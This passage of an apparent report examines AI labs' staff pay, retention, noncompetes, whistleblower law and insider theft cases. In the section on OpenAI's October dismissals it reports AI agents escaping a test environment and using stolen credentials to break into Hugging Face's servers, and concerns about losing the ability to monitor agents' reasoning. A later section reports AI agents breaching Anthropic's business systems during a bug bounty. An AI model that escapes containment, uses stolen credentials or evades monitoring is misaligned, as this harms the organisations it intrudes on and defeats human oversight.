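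In August 2024 Google paid more than $2 billion in a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer and part of his team. Shazeer left for OpenAI less than two years later. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, which prepares training data, in a deal that made Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI. In 2026 Nvidia hired the team behind Essential AI, including Ashish Vaswani, who helped invent the transformer, as Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reports.

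In these deals, companies pay for things that a thief could not easily copy. The same Axios article lists judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to attract other scientists. A company that buys a team gets all of this legally, and probably some algorithmic insights too. Even so, Google's $2 billion secured Shazeer's services only for as long as he was willing to provide them.

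### Staff shares after the 2026 listings

SpaceX, which competes with OpenAI and Anthropic in AI, listed its shares in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion. OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing in June, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead amid mounting safety concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that OpenAI now plans to wait until 2027.

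Anthropic's filings show how much its staff would lose by leaving. On 30 September, holders of its options had paper gains of about $119 billion. About $73 billion of that had vested, and the remaining $46 billion depended mostly on staying at the company. Most of its restricted stock units also require four years' service, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

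Andrew Benson, who runs Hill.com, a marketplace for shares in private companies, said that Anthropic's staff understood what they would give up by leaving, so very few had left. His firm estimates that about 5,100 of Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold shares worth more than $1 million, and about 600 of them hold more than $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*. The research firm Sacra counts only about 2,800 millionaires, even including former employees. Benson's comment is about retention, and he does not say how many employees would have stayed anyway.

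Limits on share sales mean that staff can turn this wealth into cash only gradually. They could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and may sell another 35 per cent after Anthropic publishes its first results as a listed company. After that, most must set the number of shares, the price and the date well in advance. Staff don't have to remain employees while they wait, since they can leave and sell their vested shares later. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, the limits are meant to prevent insider trading and let executives discuss confidential matters with staff more openly. The limits may therefore lead the company to share more sensitive information internally.

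The listing will also make Anthropic's shares less attractive to new recruits. Early options gained about 160 times their price. A recruit who joins at a valuation of $1.5 trillion would do as well only if the company came to be worth about $240 trillion, roughly twice the world's annual economic output. New recruits will get grants that look more like Google's, and the company will have to give them other reasons to stay.

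### Computing power, autonomy and purpose

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, chose the company during a 2023 job search because it would put people and computing power behind the work he wanted to do. "It was actually financially not the best option that I had," he told Reuters. For a researcher whose idea takes a lot of computing power to test, a large share of a cluster can be worth more than a bonus, because money alone would not let them test it. Only a few companies can offer this, and their chips are limited, so giving one team more leaves fewer for the others.

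Giving staff autonomy costs less than raising their pay. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) cites a report by the venture capital firm SignalFire in which Anthropic's staff praised its open debate and the freedom it gave researchers. The company also offered flexible working. But the stricter security levels would limit open debate and flexible working, so a developer that adopted them would have to compensate staff for the loss, perhaps with higher pay.

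Letting researchers publish involves a similar trade-off. Published papers give researchers a reputation that their employer can't take away, and many scientists see publishing as part of the point of doing research. Apple, despite its secrecy, began letting its AI researchers publish in 2016, partly because they were hard to recruit otherwise. But a paper may also reveal to competitors an insight that the company wants to protect. A developer could delay publication until the method has lost most of its commercial value, though someone else may publish it first.

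One or two important hires can make it easier to recruit more, and a prominent departure can lead others to leave, so a company may reasonably pay a star more than their own work is worth. The same effect makes retention efforts fragile. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, recruited 20 of its employees before announcing her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. The start-up has since lost four co-founders. One of them, Lilian Weng, said that being a co-founder was damaging her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Axios, citing The Information, also reported that Weng was returning to OpenAI.

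Belief in a company's mission can keep employees from leaving for higher pay, provided they think the company still pursues it. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, went to Anthropic in 2024 and complained that OpenAI had put "shiny products" ahead of safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in 2025 that Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", by which he meant commitment to a mission. He said several of his employees would not even talk to Mark Zuckerberg, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. At least two other Anthropic employees reportedly went to Meta.

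Anthropic's success has made commitment harder to judge. A source told Axios that Amodei has worried that new people are coming for the money. The company reportedly asks candidates how they would feel if it gave up its ambitions for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. One candidate wrote anonymously that they had admitted the idea made them unhappy. Candidates who prepare for the interview will presumably learn to give an answer the company prefers.

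### Rising costs, sudden wealth and resentment

Companies that outbid one another can all end up paying more for the same people. OpenAI's share awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, and Jacobs reports that the company expected them to equal 46 per cent of its revenue. Technology companies average about 6 per cent before they go public. Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion in share-based pay in the first half of 2026, up from $286 million a year earlier.

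Supporters reply that staff still cost much less than computing. In 2025 Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on computing and recorded $1.2 billion in share-based pay, excluding awards that depended on the listing. If a researcher's advice saved 2 per cent of a $1 billion computing budget, the saving would cover one of DeepMind's $20 million packages for a year. Companies can also increase the supply of researchers. OpenAI runs a six-month paid residency for people from fields such as physics and neuroscience (Lazarus, 2025), and Anthropic has hired theoretical physicists. A larger supply should eventually restrain pay, but newcomers need years to gain experience with the largest training runs, and each one is another person who knows the company's methods.

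Large payments can also make it easier to leave. An employee with $100 million in vested shares can retire, or fund a start-up and hire former colleagues. A new $5 million grant is a weaker reason to stay for someone who already has 20 times as much. Supporters can point out that many rich researchers keep working because they want to influence the technology during a period they consider decisive. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, Anthropic employees who joined before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company will give three times as much. The match is valuable to employees who care about giving, but it applies to shares they already own, so it gives them no reason to stay until the next grant vests.

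Uneven pay causes trouble among those who remain. When OpenAI rewarded a third of its staff in August 2025, some of the other two thirds surely worked beside people who received the award. Amodei refused to match Meta's offers for this reason. He said that an employee should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague just because Zuckerberg happened to pick them. Bosworth's answer at Meta was that a few leadership roles command a premium. A company that doesn't pay the premium will lose some of those leaders, but paying it may upset other staff enough that they leave or leak information.

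Equal pay scales do not solve the problem, because the value of a share grant depends heavily on its date. In May 2024 Anthropic advertised an administrative job, arranging meetings and processing expenses, at $140,000 to $190,000 plus shares. Benson thinks that someone who took a modest position then could now be richer than a recently hired executive. This difference has little to do with fairness, though the executive may accept it as luck.

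### What pay does against a recruiter

Good pay gives some protection against bribery. RAND assumes that a crime syndicate or industrial spy can spend up to $1 million on an entire operation, which is less than the average OpenAI employee received in shares in 2025. An employee who took a bribe would get only part of that sum and would risk prison and the loss of several million dollars in unvested shares. Pay offers less protection against leading states, which can spend far more. It also does little to deter contractors and suppliers' staff from taking bribes, since they may have access to the same systems without receiving any shares.

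Owning shares is not enough by itself to deter an employee from selling a secret. If an employee held $10 million of shares in a company worth $1.5 trillion, and a leak reduced the company's value by 0.1 per cent, shareholders would lose $1.5 billion in total, but the employee would lose only $10,000. The threat of dismissal and prosecution matters much more, and its strength depends on the chance of being caught.

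A four-year vesting schedule doesn't deter a planted employee, who has no wish to leave, and money may not help someone whose family a foreign government is threatening. Anthropic warns in its IPO filing that people might seek jobs there under false identities and that outsiders might pressure employees into sharing data, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Supporters of incentives generally answer that they are meant to keep honest staff, and that vetting and access controls have to address these other threats.

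A sense of purpose also gives staff a reason to stay, but it is less straightforward as a security measure. An employee who joined to make AI safe and now believes the company has abandoned that aim may refuse any bribe but still help someone recruiting insiders who claims to share that concern.

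## The case for open discussion and free movement of staff

Advocates of openness think companies exaggerate the harm done by staff who talk and change jobs, and overlook the drawbacks of secrecy. They argue that research improves when people carry ideas from one company to another, and that staff are among the few people who can see dangerous conduct inside a developer. They also want disillusioned employees to have a legitimate place to take their concerns.

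The two arguments are for different freedoms, because a researcher can change jobs without discussing the old employer's methods and can report a danger while staying at the same company.

### Silicon Valley and Route 128

The economic argument began with a comparison of Silicon Valley and Route 128, a highway outside Boston. Route 128's technology companies rivalled Silicon Valley's in the 1960s and 1970s but fell behind in the 1980s. The political scientist AnnaLee Saxenian argued in her 1994 book *Regional Advantage* that staff mobility helped explain the difference. Engineers in Silicon Valley often moved to competitors or start-ups and took their experience with them, whereas Route 128 companies expected people to stay for a whole career. Californian employers had tried suing people who left, but the cases dragged on or settled nothing, and most companies came to accept high turnover.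 Data General, a leading Route 128 company, repeatedly sued competitors and former employees, as Providence Business News' *Noncompete-clause tyranny* recounts.

Saxenian attributed the difference to business culture. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco objects that this leaves the culture itself unexplained, since companies everywhere would rather not lose valued staff to competitors. Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, proposed that the law shaped the culture. Massachusetts enforced noncompetes and California did not, so Californian employers had to accept departures and adapted their habits to them. California adopted its rule while the young state was trying to combine Spanish, Mexican and English law into one legal code, so the success of the technology industry cannot have caused it.

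Gilson argues that job moves mainly spread tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing the work. Companies may all benefit from this movement and still try to prevent it. Suppose five developers each discover one method a year. Each method saves $100 million in computing for any company that uses it, and earns the company that discovered it another $50 million as long as no other company has it. If nobody can change jobs, each company gains $150 million. If job moves spread every method immediately, each company loses the $50 million but uses all five methods, so it gains $500 million. A company that could hold its own staff while recruiting from the other four would gain $550 million. Each company therefore wants to restrain its own staff, but if they all do so, each gains only $150 million. Gilson argues that California's ban on noncompete agreements solved this problem by denying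 restraints to everyone.

The invented figures leave out the cost of making discoveries. A company may spend less on finding new methods if it expects competitors to have them within months, and Gilson himself warns that weaker protection reduces the incentive to innovate. He also doubts that other regions could repeat California's success just by copying its law.

Later scholars have challenged the story more directly. Martin Kenney and Urs von Burg argued in 1999 that the two regions had specialised in different technologies. Silicon Valley made semiconductors, which went into one new product after another, while Route 128 depended on minicomputers, which personal computers displaced. In *The Case for Noncompetes* (2020), the law professors Jonathan Barnett and Ted Sichelman concluded that differences in noncompete enforcement could not adequately explain why the regions diverged. With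 only two regions to compare, it is hard to separate the effect of the law from the effects of their other differences. Researchers have since measured the effects of noncompetes across many more places and companies.

Evidence from the AI industry is also inconclusive. OpenAI and Anthropic developed under California's rule against noncompetes, but Google DeepMind does leading work in London, where it uses them. Saxenian and Gilson were also explaining regional growth rather than secrecy. If they are right, Silicon Valley prospered partly because its companies could not keep what they knew to themselves. That helps an industry whose companies learn from one another, but it would not reassure a government that fears some staff will move to a foreign laboratory.

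### What staff can see

An employee may know that a company has cut a test short or misdescribed a model long before a customer or regulator finds out. In May 2024, OpenAI released its GPT-4 Omni model on schedule although employees had objected to the timetable. A company representative later said that it had "squeezed" the safety testing into a week, according to Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024). OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

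People who can easily find another job take less of a risk when they criticise their employer. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that his safety team had been struggling to get computing power. He also wanted the company to put much more effort into security and confidentiality, so his complaint was not about too much secrecy. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reports that within days Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that it was acceptable to delay releases if the company had not reached its safety bar. Leike joined Anthropic the same month, which a senior DeepMind researcher with a one-year noncompete could not have done.

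### Shares in exchange for silence

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as AI approached human abilities, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. He refused to sign a promise never to disparage the company, even though this put nearly $2 million of his vested shares at risk under OpenAI's old exit terms.

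A confidentiality agreement covers particular information. A non-disparagement agreement can also cover opinions and public facts, so it can silence a former employee who does not intend to reveal any secrets. It therefore adds little security beyond what a confidentiality agreement already provides.

When OpenAI dropped the terms that May, it said it had released all current and former employees from them. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from going to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley demanded proof of the changes in a letter at the start of August. His staff had asked for the company's employment agreements in July but, Press Herald reports, had not received them.

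*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that private companies still have this kind of leverage, because staff often depend on company-run sales to cash in their shares. Anthropic's listing should weaken the company's hold over vested shares as the limits on selling them expire, but OpenAI remains private.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" (quoted in NBC Los Angeles, *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*). LawAI, a legal research institute, highlights their complaint that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers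 they feared were still legal.

The letter's signatories asked companies to give up non-disparagement terms and to set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that staff should use a proper internal process first if there was one. They claimed a right to go public only if the other routes failed. Their views were therefore much closer to the security specialists' position than the word "openness" suggests.

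### Whistleblower protections

California and the European Union now protect some people who report dangers from AI. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would add federal protection.

| | California's SB 53 | European Union | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
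| What they may report | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the state's frontier AI law | Breaches of the EU's AI Act | Breaches of federal law, substantial and specific dangers, and security lapses that could allow theft |
| Whom they may tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with power to investigate | An internal channel or a public authority; the public in limited cases | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, and managers or colleagues with power to act |

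Since January 2026, SB 53 has required the largest developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers and to send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But it sets a high threshold. Sayidali and colleagues point out that a danger counts as catastrophic only if it could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. An engineer who expected a flaw to cause $200 million in damage would have to show that the company was also breaking some law.

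The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Whoever receives a report must normally respond within three months, and an employer that punishes the whistleblower must prove it had another reason. Staff may go public if nobody acts in time or if the danger is imminent. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to manage serious risks and protect the models against theft, so a report of poor security could be covered. The directive probably does much less for a researcher in San Francisco whose contract falls under American law.

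The Senate bill would also protect an employee who warned that weak security could let someone steal a state-of-the-art model, even if the company had broken no law. Employees could complain to the Department of Labor and, if it had not decided within 180 days, sue in federal court and request a jury trial. Those who won would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay, and compensation that included legal costs. Employees could not sign these rights away in a contract. The bill would not protect people who go to journalists or outside safety organisations.

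Sayidali and colleagues find other gaps in the bill. It would stop companies from enforcing confidentiality agreements against whistleblowers, but employees who do not know this may keep quiet anyway. In finance, an SEC rule solves this problem by making it an offence just to impose such an agreement, and one company paid an $18 million penalty under it. The bill also leaves out unpaid outsiders who test models, and leaves unclear whether cancelling someone's shares counts as retaliation. Karl Koch, one of the three writers, runs the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a non-profit that advises AI company staff and campaigns for stronger laws.

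Congress has not passed any of this. Grassley tried to hurry the bill through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, he and Senator Chris Coons had proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the defence bill's future as uncertain too. Any bill that does not pass by early January lapses with the current Congress.

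A third proposal could affect Californian staff who already have protection. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft, includes a section against retaliation. But it would replace frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Its sponsors have since split the draft into separate bills, and the one on frontier safety had not yet had a hearing by September.

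### OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The dismissals followed an incident, disclosed by OpenAI in July, in which a group of its AI agents escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) explains that OpenAI let two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records of the incident. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation.

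OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a 9 October statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what they had described. It denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns and said it forgave mistakes made in good faith. It also said it was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

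The researchers say OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the researchers' letter says he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

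The letter, addressed to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, says the three followed the working norms of the time and coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. It mentions that Wang once opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive. It also denies that they were the source of a press report about new model designs whose reasoning would be harder to monitor, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

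The published evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the three of mishandling, and they may not know everything its investigators found. Both sides could be partly right. Employees can break a written policy while following their team's usual practice, and a company may enforce a policy more strictly against its critics.

Whatever the reason for the dismissals, the researchers fear that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Before October, OpenAI seems to have tolerated a good deal of public dissent. Korbak had posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. Wang and 1,385 others had signed a petition asking the government to slow AI development, and she guessed that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all staff at frontier developers. If colleagues cannot find out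 what the three did wrong, they are safest avoiding outside evaluators. OpenAI may have good legal reasons for keeping the details private, but the boundary remains unclear. Nobody has measured how many employees have stopped speaking out.

The letter asked OpenAI to set out how staff may work with external safety organisations. OpenAI said that it agreed with the letter's recommendations. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, a newsletter article largely sympathetic to the three, thezvi regards clear rules as an important early test of that agreement. Clear rules would also help the security team, because someone whose job is to give outsiders confidential information needs to know exactly what they may share.

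### How secrecy and reporting can coexist

Security specialists reply that a company can keep its methods secret and still let staff report danger. Staff can usually describe how an AI agent broke into another company's servers without explaining how the developer trained it. RAND's framework includes whistleblower protection from its second level, so a company that follows it would set up a reporting channel before it introduces formal compartments.

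But RAND's provision is narrower than the open letter's demands. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe a way for staff to report "security concerns (including insider abuses)" without fear of reprisal. This might not cover a researcher worried about a rushed safety test. At the fourth level, they also recommend that companies review what staff publish and restrict their social media posts, but a reviewer assigned to remove secrets could easily remove criticism too.

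Sometimes a researcher cannot report a danger without revealing a secret. A researcher who warned that a new model design would hide the model's reasoning might have to describe the design, which could be one of the company's most valuable insights. The person who receives the warning must therefore have clearance to hear it, and in a compartmentalised company the researcher's friends and even a senior safety manager may lack that clearance. American trade-secret law protects people who confidentially disclose a secret to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of law, but it does not cover reports of dangers that are legal.

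American intelligence agencies have long faced this problem. Under a 1998 law, their staff can take an urgent concern that involves secrets to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees in Congress. In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and Congress learned of its existence only because the inspector general told the committees. Letting staff complain to someone with clearance does little good if the managers they are complaining about can block the complaint.

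An AI developer could assign a board committee, a government office or an outside evaluator under contract to receive staff complaints. The recipients would need access to every compartment, which would make them an obvious target for spies, so the group should be small. It should also be independent of the security team. Monitoring software may flag an employee who gathers documents for a complaint, because this resembles theft. Staff could avoid this by telling the recipients where the documents are instead of copying them.

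The channel must also protect people from losing money. Suppose an engineer earns $400,000 a year and has a $4 million share grant that vests over four years. The company dismisses the engineer for reporting a danger, and a year later a court orders it to take the engineer back. By then the engineer has lost $400,000 in salary and $1 million in shares. Under the Senate bill, double back pay would come to $800,000 if the court counted only salary, so the engineer would need a further award to recover the other $600,000. AIWI, Koch's organisation, wants courts to be able to intervene as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation, which would shorten the wait.

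A company must still be able to dismiss someone who leaks, including someone who has raised a valid concern. An independent reviewer with clearance to see the evidence could check such a dismissal without making the secrets public. In OpenAI's case, that reviewer could have told the remaining staff whether the three had broken a rule they had reason to know about.

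## Do secrets leave through departures, theft or break-ins?

A developer should spend its money on retaining staff if it loses most of its secrets when people change jobs, and on access controls if it loses more to copied files or intruders. Only a handful of cases involving AI developers have reached the courts or the press. They record what somebody took, or allegedly tried to take, but cannot show whether better pay or a noncompete would have changed the outcome.

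### A year of uploads at Google

Linwei Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software for its AI data centres. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, he moved confidential files to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The files covered Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. According to the first indictment, there were more than 500 files. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites a later count of about 14,000 pages, 105 of which contained trade secrets.

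By June 2022, Ding was reportedly in talks to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup, and in 2023 he founded his own company. Prosecutors said he did not tell Google about either. While he was in China, someone else scanned his entry badge to make it look as if he was at the office. He was still employed at Google during those months, so its turnover figures would have counted him as retained.

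Google learned of further uploads in December 2023, more than 18 months after the first. According to court documents described in ABC News' *Chinese national arrested after allegedly stealing AI trade secrets from Google*, Ding told an internal investigator that he only wanted evidence of his work and did not intend to leave. He soon booked a one-way ticket to Beijing and resigned. Google then learned that he had pitched his company to investors in China, and the FBI searched his home.

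A San Francisco jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and trade secret theft in January 2026. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions but left the theft convictions in place. He ruled that the evidence did not show Ding knew or intended, while copying the files, that his actions would benefit the Chinese government, according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to a year less a day in prison, well above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

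Ding's lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could open much of what he took. The jury convicted him anyway. If the lawyers were right about the access, compartmentalisation could have reduced the loss. An egress limit would have done little because the files were so small.

### Two lawsuits over staff who joined OpenAI

Proving that a rival gained secrets by hiring someone is much harder. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued its former engineer Xuechen Li, alleging that he copied confidential material about its Grok models after accepting a job offer from OpenAI and selling $7 million of xAI shares.

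A month later xAI sued OpenAI as well. It claimed that eight former employees had taken Grok source code and other confidential information with them, according to Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026. She found that xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI induced anyone to steal, or that the eight used stolen secrets at OpenAI. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that xAI asked for six months to look for more evidence, and that Lin refused on the grounds that xAI should have investigated before suing. OpenAI called the request an attempt to "bully" former employees.

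xAI amended its complaint to focus on Li, and on 15 June Lin dismissed it again. Chen (2026), in *xAI's lawsuit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets has been thrown out*, notes that she did so with prejudice, so xAI cannot file the same claims again. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new employee about past work does not amount to encouraging theft. Neither ruling found that the engineers had taken nothing. xAI failed to connect the alleged copying to OpenAI, and its suit against Li is a separate matter.

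Lin's reasoning implies that developers have little protection against what former employees say in their next job. Almost every interviewer asks candidates what they have worked on, and a candidate who answers in too much detail may reveal a method without either of them intending it.

Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed on 10 July 2026, makes more allegations about OpenAI's own conduct. It concerns unreleased devices and manufacturing methods, not AI models, but AI research could leak in the same ways. Apple's investigation began with Chang Liu, an electrical engineer who left for OpenAI in January 2026. According to Mint's *What Apple accuses OpenAI of in explosive trade secret lawsuit?* (2026), Apple alleges that he kept his work laptop, discovered that a software fault still let him into internal systems, and downloaded dozens of confidential files while working for OpenAI. Apple also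 accuses Tang Tan, a former Apple vice president who is now OpenAI's chief hardware officer, of asking candidates to bring components to interviews.

Anadolu Agency's *Could Apple's lawsuit become OpenAI's biggest legal threat?* reports a further allegation that OpenAI circulated an internal Apple document about exit security and advised recruits on how to avoid scrutiny when they left. Apple says more than 400 of its former employees now work at OpenAI, and accepts that hiring them was lawful. OpenAI replied that it had no interest in other companies' trade secrets. Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* reports that in August Apple said it had reason to believe at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information. These allegations are Apple's, and no court had ruled on any of them when it sued.

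If Apple is right about Liu, keeping him at the company might have prevented the loss, but collecting his laptop and closing his accounts would have cost far less. Neither measure would stop candidates from describing Apple's plans in a job interview.

### A recorder in a conference room

On 30 September 2026, a specialist team searching OpenAI's San Francisco offices for surveillance equipment found a hidden recording device in an executive conference room. Federal prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, who had worked there as an engineer since July 2025, with trying to intercept conversations. They allege that the device was installed around 28 September and that investigators found a similar one in his bag, according to The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office*. He first appeared in court on 13 October. He is presumed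 innocent and faces up to five years in prison if convicted.

The prosecutors' complaint also describes inquiries about meeting rooms and calendars and a plan to place more devices. The complaint does not explain what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. The company used its own AI models to help trace the device. It reduced his access in stages and dismissed him on the day of his arrest, a date it had coordinated with the FBI, according to Daily Pakistan's *Saudi Engineer faces up to 5 Years in Jail* (2026).

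If the charge is true, the target was conversation among senior staff, which file permissions and egress limits do not protect. OpenAI's physical search found the device, apparently within days. The room had no security camera, so investigators relied on footage from elsewhere in the offices. The accused was a current employee, so better retention would have made no difference.

### Break-ins that needed no disloyal employee

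Early in 2023, a hacker entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Two unnamed people gave this account to the New York Times, whose story the Honolulu Star-Advertiser published as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024).

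OpenAI executives told staff and the board about the hack that April, but not the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer or partner information and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at the company, later wrote to the board that it was doing too little to keep foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He said OpenAI dismissed him in 2024 for leaking other information, and he called the decision political. The company said his security concerns had not led to his departure and disputed his description of the incident. Outsiders might still not know what the hacker took if two people had not spoken to the newspaper.

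In October 2026 the start-up Cathedral told Anthropic that it had entered Anthropic's business systems while taking part in a programme that pays outsiders for finding security flaws. Cathedral's researchers had tried for several days to break in and failed. Its AI agents then found a way in through other companies' business software in under 12 hours, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. The agents reached meeting transcripts, salary records, job offers and internal messages.

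Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations. Anthropic's monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company closed the access the same day.

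The two companies disagree about how serious the breach was. Anthropic accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it followed industry practice and accessed as little data as possible. Both had commercial reasons for their accounts, since Cathedral sells cybersecurity to the government and Anthropic was about to list its shares. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, examined the findings and considered them serious, according to Inc. Russia's summary of a Washington Post report. The messages reportedly included discussion of Anthropic's most advanced models. Salary records and job offers could help a rival decide whom to approach and how much to pay, so a break-in may lead to departures.

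| Case | Asset taken or targeted | Who was responsible, or stands accused | Where it stands | Control that could have helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Designs and software for AI computing clusters | Employee, working secretly for other companies | Convicted of theft; appealing | Narrower access to documents; checks on uploads to personal accounts |
| Li and others, xAI | Source code and research information (alleged) | Staff leaving for OpenAI | Suit against OpenAI dismissed for good; Li sued separately | Review of file transfers before departure |
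| Liu and others, Apple | Device designs and manufacturing methods (alleged) | Former employees and job candidates | Allegations not tested at trial | Collecting equipment and closing accounts; exit interviews |
| Recording device, OpenAI | Executives' conversations (alleged) | Employee | Charged in October 2026 | Room searches, which found it; cameras near sensitive rooms |
| Forum intrusion, OpenAI | Discussions of model design | Outside hacker | Company handled it privately | Separate compartments for sensitive discussion |
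| Cathedral, Anthropic | Internal messages, transcripts and personnel records | Outside researchers | Access closed; seriousness disputed | Limits on what outside business software can reach |

In these cases, people took, or allegedly wanted, documents, code and conversations. None involved the confirmed loss of a frontier model's weights. Retaining staff could plausibly have prevented the losses that xAI and Apple allege, and perhaps Ding's copying, though he started before he had another job.

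### What CERT found about insider theft

A larger body of evidence comes from CERT, a cybersecurity programme at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected American insider cases for more than two decades. *A Preliminary Model of Insider Theft of Intellectual Property* (Moore, Cappelli and colleagues, 2011) covers 48 people or groups whom American courts had tried for stealing confidential information. Of the thieves, 56 per cent held technical jobs and 75 per cent were still employees when they stole. Almost three quarters had permission to access what they stole. None used the special privileges of a system administrator, so tighter control of administrators would not have stopped them.

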